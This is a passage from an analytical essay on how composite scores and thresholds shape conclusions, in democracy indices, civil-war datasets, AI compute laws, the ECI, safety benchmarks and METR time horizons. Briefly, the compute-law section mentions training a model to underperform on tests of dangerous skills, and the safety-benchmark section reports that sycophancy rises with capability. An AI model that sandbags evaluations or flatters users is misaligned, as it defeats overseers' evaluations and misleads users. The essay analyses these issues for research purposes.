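V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with *P* = 0.5 and a perfect *L* would score exactly 0.5. For 2025, the US scored 0.74 on the electoral index and 0.57 on the liberal one, but solving the formula for *L* also gives about 0.74. The liberal index is lower because the formula is stricter, so the gap is not evidence that American courts and checks on power were in worse shape than American elections. The liberal component did drop from the year before, for which the same calculation gives an *L* of about 0.89.

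### Composite scores for AI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a percentage score for progress towards artificial general intelligence, which it defines as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains, taken from a standard psychological theory of human abilities, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

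| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

These figures are enough to recalculate the score under other rules. Multiplying the domain scores gives both models zero, because neither could store new long-term memories. V-Dem's compromise would halve their additive scores, to 13.5% and 28.5%. If a later model had perfect memory storage but otherwise matched GPT-5, its additive score would be 67%, compared with GPT-5's 57%. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be 61%, compared with GPT-5's 0. The same improvement would therefore look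 like modest progress on the additive score and an enormous breakthrough on the geometric mean.

The scores also depend on how the domains are divided. Older versions of the psychological theory treated memory storage and retrieval as one ability. Merging them would leave nine domains, and with equal weights GPT-5's score would rise to 61% and GPT-4's to 28%.

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no set of positive weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The ranking is therefore much more robust than the percentages, and "57% of the way to AGI" reflects the scoring rule as much as it reflects GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, and warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. This supports multiplying the domain scores, or at least publishing all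 ten alongside the total, as they do.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which a private testing company maintains, shows the effect of changing the components. Version 3 averaged ten benchmarks with equal weights. For version 4, in January 2026, the company replaced three benchmarks that had become too easy for the best models with harder ones, and sorted the ten into four equally weighted groups. The top score fell from 73 to about 50, though no model had become less capable. The company released version 5 in October 2026. Scores from different versions do not form a trend unless someone reruns the old models on the new tests.

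Weights matter most when models are close. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but as a coding agent it scored about the same as Fable 5.2. In a hypothetical index with four equally weighted groups, if model A leads model B by 8 points in coding and trails by 3 in each of the others, B comes out ahead by a quarter of a point. Few people could justify a weight of 25% for coding over one of 28%, but raising it to 28% and sharing the rest equally would put A ahead.

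Tests with equal weights can still have unequal influence. If every model scores between 88% and 92% on one test and between 20% and 60% on another, the second will almost entirely determine the ranking. A test gains influence as the models' scores spread out and loses it as they all approach full marks, so the effective weights change over time without anyone deciding to change them. The ECI avoids chosen weights by estimating from the data how informative each benchmark is. An index maker could publish the range of ranks that each model gets under different reasonable weights. If models A and B each rank first under some of those weights, readers would learn that the data cannot establish which is better.

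### Where a civil war begins

Cut-offs turn a matter of degree into a yes or no. UCDP includes a conflict in its data if it causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a year, and classes it as a war from 1,000. Both numbers are conventions. Raising the cut-off removes small insurgencies and leaves events that almost anyone would call a war.

To examine how much such choices matter, Sambanis (2004), in *What Is Civil War?*, ran a single statistical model on 12 codings of when civil wars began, with the same explanatory data and nearly always the same years, 1960 to 1993. One coding had 58 war starts in that period and another had 116. The correlation between two codings of war starts was sometimes below 0.5. Researchers disagreed more about when wars began and ended than about whether they had happened.

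Poorer countries had a higher risk of civil war in every version, although the size of the effect varied almost threefold. Countries with larger populations had a higher risk in nearly every version. The results for most other supposed causes depended on the version. Economic growth raised the risk in some versions and lowered it in others. Mountainous terrain, which some theories emphasise because it gives rebels places to hide, was significant only in the Correlates of War project's list and a closely related one.

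The clearest evidence about the cut-off comes from two lists coded by the same research team, one of all armed conflicts and the other of wars only. Ethnic diversity clearly raised the risk of armed conflict in general, but its link with full-scale war was not statistically significant. In one version of the analysis, political instability was significant only for wars. Researchers might therefore disagree about whether ethnic divisions lead to violence because they used different lists. Both results could be right if diversity makes small conflicts more common without making them more likely to escalate.

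Even the result for population may depend partly on the cut-off. A thousand deaths is a much higher threshold for a country of one million people than for India. In the list with a threshold of only 200 deaths, which includes more small wars in small countries, the effect of population was no longer significant in one of the two versions.

It also matters whether a threshold applies to each year or to the whole conflict. Sambanis imagines a conflict that kills 600 people in its first year, almost none in the next three and 600 in the year after. It could count as a civil war if the rule is 1,000 deaths in total, but not if the rule is 1,000 in one year. An annual threshold can also split one long war into several, if the fighting rises and falls. (These examples assume that the counts are accurate, and battle deaths often go unreported.)

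Later work supports this. Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis (2019), in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*, built a new list of civil wars for 1945 to 2016 and used it to repeat earlier studies. The results often weakened or reversed. According to the PIC Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, they repeated seven studies, on questions such as whether power-sharing works after civil wars and whether oil states are more prone to them. The original findings may still be right, since the new list also reflects a particular concept of civil war. But because results can depend on the list, researchers should specify which one they used when they report a finding about "civil war".

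One response is to avoid cut-offs altogether. Sambanis suggests that researchers could record levels of violence on a continuum and identify wars afterwards. Collier and Adcock (1999), in *Democracy and Dichotomies*, discuss the same choice for democracy. They cite research in which a graded measure revealed effects on war that a yes-or-no measure would have missed, and other research in which the results changed with the cut-off. They still accept cut-offs for some purposes, because someone who studies transitions to democracy as events needs a point at which the event happens. They think the choice should depend on what the researcher wants to do with the concept.

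### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers usually can't avoid a cut-off, because a company has to know whether a duty applies to it. Several AI laws base theirs on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 and includes later fine-tuning in the count. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26.

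For standard language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text used to train it. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold and below California's.

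Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for this kind of rule. More compute generally makes models more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, when no one can yet test the model. The amount is also hard to manipulate. A company can train a model to do well on a benchmark, or to do badly on a test of dangerous skills, but it cannot easily get the benefit of a huge training run without paying for one. Because such runs are expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely.

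*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for such thresholds to be reliable. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4, from early 2023, required about 2 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the EU's compute threshold and GPT-4 above it, even though DeepSeek-V3 did better on most standard benchmarks with about a sixth of the compute. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and less capable GPT-4.5, partly because the company had shifted effort to later stages of training, which improved reasoning at lower cost.

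The larger problem is that a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability each year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, though the rate depends heavily on the score chosen. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. These are costs of running models, and they reflect cheaper chips as well as better methods, so they don't translate directly into training compute. An earlier Epoch AI study estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a capability that first required 10^26 operations would require only 10^25 a little over two years later. If training compute fell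 13-fold a year, as running costs do, this would take about 11 months.

The meaning of a battle-death threshold can also change over time. Fazal (2014) points out in *Dead Wrong?* that wounded soldiers are now much more likely to survive, so a war of a given intensity may produce fewer deaths than it once did. That change took decades, whereas a legal threshold for AI can become outdated between the vote on a law and the date it takes effect.

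Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold every year to keep covering the same capabilities, but it would soon catch many ordinary models, and a capability that everyone already has may no longer deserve attention. They could instead raise it to cover only the few largest training runs, and accept that older dangerous capabilities will spread to models below it. Which is better depends on whether the law is meant to watch for new dangers at the frontier or to control known ones. Compute is a reasonable proxy for the first purpose but a poor one for the second, because a model that can help make a weapon is just as dangerous if it took little compute to train.

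The existing laws leave room for correction. The EU's threshold is only a presumption, which a developer can contest, and the Commission can change the number. It can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. But the state's strictest duties apply only to developers that exceed the compute threshold and also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. As with multiplication, a high value on one criterion can't make up for a low value on the other. A small company with a highly capable model trained with little compute could escape those duties in California and still come under the EU's rules if the Commission designated the model.

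## Correlation and latent-variable studies of democracy and AI capability

Researchers can estimate the weights in an index from how its component scores vary together, instead of choosing them. They treat democracy or capability as a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that influences all the scores, and look for the values that best explain the pattern. Disagreement among the scores also gives a margin of error for each estimate.

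### How many imperfect scores become one estimate

The simplest version assumes that each score depends on the latent variable in a straight line:

score = loading × latent value + error.

The loading is how strongly a score responds to the latent variable. The error is whatever affects only one test, such as confusing instructions. If ten equally good tests have unrelated errors, the error in their average is about a third of a single test's. Tests that correlate strongly with the others get high loadings and much more weight than tests that don't.

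Test scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line fits them badly at the ends. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses an S-shaped curve instead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the version behind the ECI:

score = logistic(*a* × (*C* − *D*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope, or *discrimination*. When *a* = 1, a model should score 50% if its capability equals the difficulty, 27% if it is one unit below and 88% if it is two units above.

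A benchmark's slope determines how quickly it separates models. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 ECI points.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better for distinguishing two models with ECI scores near 145, but it gives little information about models far above or below that level.

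### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together because neither is known beforehand. Suppose model X scores 50% on benchmark A and 12% on benchmark B, both with a slope of 1. Benchmark B is then about two units harder than A. If model Y has taken only B and scored 50%, it is about two units more capable than X, and the equation predicts that it would score about 88% on A. The method can therefore compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

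Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of its capability. The calculation uses only benchmark results. It allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others, and assumes that noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. For example, if a benchmark's scores typically miss an expected score of 50% by 10 points, they should miss an expected score of 90% by about 6 points.

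The result is a range of plausible capabilities for each model, which Epoch AI reports as an average and a 90% interval. The equation depends only on the differences between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would change nothing. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Neither score has an interval, and the interval of any other model describes its position relative to these two.

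These intervals depend on the equation being right. The equation has one *C* per model, so a model that is excellent at programming and poor at languages gets a single number in between, and the fitting procedure treats its uneven results as noise. The S-shape is also an assumption, and it affects whether ECI points are equal steps. Epoch AI describes the work as "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together".

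### Which countries a democracy score can tell apart

Political scientists applied latent-variable models to democracy indices well before researchers applied them to AI benchmarks. In *Democracy as a Latent Variable*, Treier and Jackman (2008) applied one to the components of Polity and found "considerable" measurement error, enough to affect the results of studies that use democracy as an explanatory variable. They concluded that many researchers had been too confident in Polity's precision.

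Random error in an explanatory variable makes its effect look smaller than it is. If error makes up 20% of the variance in a democracy score, a simple regression will on average find 80% of the true effect. *Rival Strategies of Validation* (Seawright and Collier 2014) reports two estimates of the error share for Freedom House scores, 7% from Shen and Williamson and 15% to 20% from Bollen and Paxton. These two studies used different statistical models, so the estimated error depends on the assumptions.

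The problem is worse for research on changes within countries. Suppose 80% of the variance in a score comes from lasting differences between countries, 10% from real changes over time and 10% from errors that vary by year. Once a researcher removes the lasting differences, error makes up half of the remaining variance, and the estimated effect is about half the true one.

One response is to combine several indices. *Democratic Compromise* (Pemstein, Meserve and Melton, 2010) combines ten existing scales into the Unified Democracy Scores, which give each country an estimate for each year, with a margin of error. These estimates are at least as reliable as the best of the ten scales. Across country-years, the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

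Melton, Meserve and Pemstein (2026) point out in *Unified Democracy Scores (UDS)* that users can also calculate the probability that one country was more democratic than another. Suppose two countries score 1.0 and 1.3, each with an independent standard error of 0.2. The standard error of the difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, and the probability that the second country is really more democratic is about 86%. If the gap were 0.6, the probability would be 98%, but a ranking would show the same order in both cases.

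Two established democracies may have the same ratings on every scale, which makes them impossible to tell apart. In *Replicating and extending the UD scores*, the guide to the democracyData software package, a model of twelve measures with long coverage produced only 1,625 different scores for 7,058 country-years. Adding more scales doesn't necessarily help. In another of the guide's models, five yes-or-no measures all have cutoffs between 0.66 and 0.93 standard deviations above the average. They help to classify countries near those cutoffs, but any two countries well above them get the same rating on all five.

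### Agreement between indices that share a source

In democracyData's reproduction of the 2011 release of the Unified Democracy Scores, a single latent variable accounted for 92% of the variance in twelve measures. This is strong evidence that the measures have something in common, but it doesn't establish that what they share is only democracy.

Suppose true differences in democracy account for 70% of the variance in each of two indices. Another 20% comes from a bias they share because their coders read the same newspapers, and the last 10% is unrelated error. The two indices will correlate at 0.9, although only 0.7 of that comes from democracy. A latent-variable model cannot separate the shared bias from the construct, so it will treat both as democracy and report too small a margin of error. An index without the bias would correlate less with these two, so the model would give it less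 weight.

Some democracy measures share data as well as newspapers. *Relationships between democracy measures*, another guide to the same package, groups measures by how similar their scores are. The various versions of Polity end up near the Unified Democracy Scores, as expected, since those scores are calculated partly from Polity. If a researcher checked a finding from Polity against the Unified Democracy Scores, part of any agreement would come from using the same data twice.

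Including several indices from one project also gives that project more influence over what the latent variable measures. democracyData's model of 27 measures from 2006 to 2018 included seven V-Dem indices, two of which are the additive and multiplicative versions of electoral democracy. V-Dem's electoral index had a loading of 0.997 in that model, compared with 0.859 for Polity. In the model of twelve long-running measures, which included only one V-Dem index, Polity had the higher loading, at 0.990 compared with 0.924 for V-Dem. The two models also cover different periods, so the mix of measures may not explain the whole change.

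Researchers can look for shared bias by comparing sources that work independently. Bollen and Paxton concluded that Freedom House's ratings favoured Catholic countries and disadvantaged Marxist ones, while ratings by the political scientist Arthur Banks had the opposite bias. If two sources disagree about Marxist countries, at least one of them must be biased, but the disagreement alone can't show which. That takes assumptions about how the errors behave. According to Seawright and Collier, critics object that many such assumptions are impossible to test, and that the results are therefore a product of the model rather than a test of it. (V-Dem uses a related model to combine the ratings of individual experts.)

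### Is there one general capability?

AI benchmarks also correlate strongly with one another. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), reviews three earlier studies, by Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Ruan and colleagues, and adds a larger one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculates a similar figure as a first step in studying safety benchmarks.

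| Study | Language models | Tests | Share of variance for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 33% of the variance the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Leaderboard benchmarks | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance the tests share |

The percentages come from different methods, so only the broad pattern is comparable. Ilić and Gignac named their factor "Artificial General Ability" after the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests. The results support the ECI to some extent, since a single score would be nearly useless if performance on one benchmark did not help predict performance on the others.

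But a large common factor can also arise because all the scores improve over time. Suppose coding and translation scores both rise by 10 points a year, but among models from the same year the two scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. Across five yearly generations, the two scores will correlate at 0.89. Someone who saw only that correlation might infer a general ability, even though a model's coding score would not help predict how well it translates compared with other models from the same year.

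Epoch AI's own data suggest that a single number does not fully describe AI progress. In April 2026, it compared progress on four measures. Progress on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, an index made from WeirdML results, showed no speedup.

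WeirdML may differ because it allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. The measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where models are easier to train because a computer can check the answers. If an index contains mostly such benchmarks, its *C* will drift towards mathematics and programming, much as the latent variable for democracy moved towards V-Dem.

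### Model size and the structured capabilities model

Kearns argues that the general factor may largely reflect model size. Psychologists developed the underlying statistical methods for human test takers, who have no equivalent of a parameter count, so the methods don't account for size when applied to AI models.

The thesis makes a different criticism of *scaling laws*, which predict performance from size or training compute. Ruan and colleagues developed a version that uses principal component analysis to condense benchmark scores into a few components, then predicts performance from those components. Principal component analysis assumes that all the variation in the scores is meaningful. If one benchmark has a confusing answer format, the resulting errors become part of the estimated capabilities, which may then predict results on a new benchmark less accurately.

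Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches in two steps:

capability = weight × log(model size) + remainder

transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + error.

Model size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, but both steps can introduce error. The transformation undoes the S-shaped curve and allows for guessing, since a model answering at random will still get about half of the two-option questions right.

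Kearns used the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025. Model size alone explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size.

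In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as spotting sarcasm, and the third on multi-step puzzles, which mostly the largest models could solve. Kearns concludes that differences in model size had created the illusion of a single general factor.

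The thesis's results don't support that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a model with the transformed scores but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. So the transformation broke up the general factor, and adding size made little difference. The number of capabilities can therefore depend heavily on the assumed curve. Size did improve the model on measures that weigh fit against complexity, which is evidence that it carries information about the scores.

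A factor that correlates with model size may still measure capability. If larger models really are more capable, a valid capability score should rise with size, just as scores on a valid vocabulary test rise with age because older children know more words.

Kearns also tested how well each approach predicts results on tasks not used to estimate capabilities. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did better than Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the average gain came from a single task. It is clearer that both methods, which use other benchmark scores, predicted much better than size alone. A score that predicts results on unfamiliar tasks is useful even if the number of capabilities it reflects is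 unknown.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A capability index should agree with other measures of capability, but a safety benchmark should measure something different. Ren and colleagues call presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and they tested which benchmarks make it possible.

They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks on a common scale, giving each benchmark the same average and spread. Each model's capability score was the weighted sum of these scores that varied most across the models. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

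| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
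| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capability, and it was hard to tell which ones from their descriptions. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions that omit the information needed to answer and another that include it. Scores on the first set correlated with capability at −0.37 and scores on the second at 0.77, since answering the second mainly takes reading comprehension. BBQ's creators meant the second set only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind had used it as a safety metric.

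The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and what turns out to be true, to test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. But the score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Confidence matches accuracy in both models, yet their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions are 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better). Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of just the gap between confidence and accuracy correlated with accuracy at 0.20. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two ways of adjusting the same model.

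A high correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark invalid, since more capable models may really be more truthful. We can't tell from the correlation whether a benchmark measures capability or a kind of safety that capability improves, which weakens the claim that such benchmarks don't measure safety. But if a score rises whenever developers train a bigger model, a higher score is still poor evidence that their safety research worked.

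A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a benchmark of pure noise would have one too. Strongly negative correlations are also labeled "low", but they deserve more attention than that label suggests. Sycophancy's correlation with capability was −0.67, about as strong as the correlation between one capability benchmark and another, but with more capable models doing worse.

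These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and reflect how developers trained them. If developers began training their largest models not to flatter users, the correlation for sycophancy could disappear or change sign. A test that looks good or bad in these results may not remain so for later models, so there is reason to recalculate the correlations for each generation, as Ren and colleagues recommend to makers of new safety benchmarks.

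### Too few independent models

Correlations from 26 models are also imprecise. If the models were independent, the 95% interval for MT-Bench's 0.79 would run from about 0.57 to 0.90, and the interval for Discrim-Eval's 0.33 would run from about −0.06 to 0.64. But many models share an architecture or training data, or are derived from the same earlier model. If the 26 models carried as much information as 10 independent ones, the intervals would be 0.31 to 0.95 for MT-Bench and −0.38 to 0.80 for Discrim-Eval, which are too wide to establish which benchmark follows capability more closely.

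Estimating several capabilities takes even more data. By Kearns's formula, a statistical model with three factors and 34 tests, like that of Burnell and colleagues, has 139 quantities to estimate. They had data on 29 language models, and their model fitted poorly by the usual standards. The ECI needs less data because it estimates one capability for each AI model, but checking whether one is enough requires an analysis that estimates several.

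A large leaderboard has fewer independent observations than entries, because many entries are modified copies of others. The 4,395 models in Kearns's data have only 64 architectures, and Ilić and Gignac kept 591 of 3,862 models after removing those that were too similar. It's also unclear what population the models represent, since companies may release only those that do well in internal tests, and the models people use change every few months.

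Democracy researchers have a milder version of the problem. The reproduction of the Unified Democracy Scores covers 9,137 country-years, but Sweden's score in 1985 is hardly independent of its score in 1984. Still, there are about 200 countries, most with long separate histories, and researchers can keep observing them over time, whereas AI models are replaced when better ones come out.

For AI, researchers can partly compensate by treating each family of models as one unit, or by estimating capabilities from some families and testing the predictions on others. They can also copy a model and change only one thing, which is impossible with countries. If a new training method raises a safety score while the capability score stays the same, the improvement can't be due to greater general capability. Researchers don't need hundreds of unrelated models to show this. Ren and colleagues cite earlier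 methods that made models harder to fool without necessarily making them more capable.

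## Reanalyses of the METR time-horizon curve

METR's time horizon also comes from an S-shaped curve, but METR bases each task's difficulty on the time people need for it, whereas Epoch AI infers difficulty from the AI models' own scores. The human times make the time horizon easy to understand, but any mistake in them carries over into the AI scores.

METR has released the data behind its time-horizon chart, so outsiders can check much of the calculation, and several people recalculated the horizons in 2026. By contrast, Munck and Verkuilen complained that many makers of democracy indices withheld their component scores.

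### From pass rates to hours

An AI model typically attempts each METR task eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits this equation to the model's results:

logit(*p*) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task, and *t* is the number of minutes the task takes people. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 50%. α is the logit for a one-minute task, and β is how much the logit falls each time the task length doubles.

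The 50% horizon is the task length at which the logit is 0, which is 2^(α/β). If α = 4.8 and β = 0.6, that is 2^8 = 256 minutes, or about four and a quarter hours. At the 80% horizon, the logit is ln(4), or about 1.39, so log₂(*t*) = (4.8 − 1.39) / 0.6 = 5.69 and *t* is about 52 minutes.

| Time the task takes people | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 92% |
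| 1 hour | 78% |
| 4 hours | 51% |
| 16 hours | 24% |

This model would fail more than a fifth of one-hour tasks despite its four-hour 50% horizon. A model with α = 9.6 and β = 1.2 would have the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of 115 minutes.

METR then plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The equation used to estimate each model's horizon doesn't include its release date, so that step doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

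Thomas Kwa, one of the main contributors to the original paper, clarifies in a January 2026 METR note that the time horizon is the amount of human work an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. It is often misread as how long the system can work by itself, but AI systems usually finish much faster than people.

### Which tasks count

The current version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks: 66 very short steps of software work (the SWAA set), 157 longer software tasks (HCAST) and 5 AI research problems that mostly involve making a program perform better (RE-Bench). None takes people more than 30 hours. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less.

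In a March 2026 METR note on modelling choices, Alexander Barry considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. METR estimates its effect by drawing random samples from the task families, tasks and attempts, and recalculating the horizon each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, this gives an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an 11-fold range. Kwa has "no idea" whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

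Barry recalculated the 50% horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most models' horizons changed little, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the RE-Bench problems were removed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar problems elsewhere. Its results may therefore be genuine, but a 40% change that depends on so few tasks is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from one model's horizon.

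The intervals cover only the kinds of tasks that METR already uses. When METR tried the method in other fields, horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, partly because the models were bad at interpreting what was on the screen. A four-hour horizon on software tasks would correspond to about two to six minutes on visual computer use.

A result from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, is more worrying for the method itself. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should be a reasonable guide to how long a job takes. Kwa does not know why the relationship is missing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR also found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks.

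If task length barely predicts success, β is close to zero and the horizon becomes almost arbitrary. With β = 0.06, a model with α = 0.3 has a horizon of 32 minutes, and one with α = 0.6 has a horizon of 17 hours. Yet their success rates on one-minute tasks are 57% and 65%, and the gap is about as small at other lengths. Anyone applying time horizons to a new field should therefore first check that longer tasks are harder for AI there.

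### How long the tasks take people

METR usually has about four people attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the recorded time is four hours, while an ordinary average would be five. Kwa reports that ordinary averages would raise the times by about 25%.

METR could not get a valid timing for 29% of the tasks, so it uses a researcher's estimate, sometimes made after consulting an expert. V-Dem also relies on judgment, but it has several experts answer each question, so it can measure how much they disagree.

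Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the true time, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A task recorded as eight hours could plausibly take anywhere from two to 32 hours. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones that METR overestimated, just as the highest scorers on a noisy exam are more likely to have been lucky. This makes the best models' horizons too long. Barry's rough correction lowers them by about 30%, but the right figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

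Another correction has the opposite effect. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task would probably have taken them longer than that. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

The times also depend on who does the work. METR hires skilled professionals, but the best engineers at AI companies would be faster. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis mentions that METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired testers on tasks from METR's own code. Most of that gap may come from their familiarity with the code rather than from skill. But if METR had used its engineers' times, it would have recorded those tasks as about a tenth as long, with no change in the AI models.

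Better timing is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. As models improve, METR will have to either spend much more on timing or rely more on estimates.

### What a 50% success rate means

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a model tends to solve some of them reliably and fail the others every time. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't usually mean that the model has an even chance each time it attempts a task of that length. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the combinations of model and task, the model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. The figure would have been about 60% if all attempts were independent, with chances that depended only on the model and the task's length.

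This affects whether a user gains anything by retrying a failed task. If each attempt were a coin toss, two attempts would give a 75% chance of at least one success. But if the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, a second attempt doesn't help, and a user would benefit more from knowing which tasks the model can do.

High reliability is even harder to measure. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very diverse tasks at each length. In the example above, the formula gives a 99% horizon of a little over one minute, but that number comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. METR also calculates the 80% horizon from the same α and β as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement.

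### When better results lower the score

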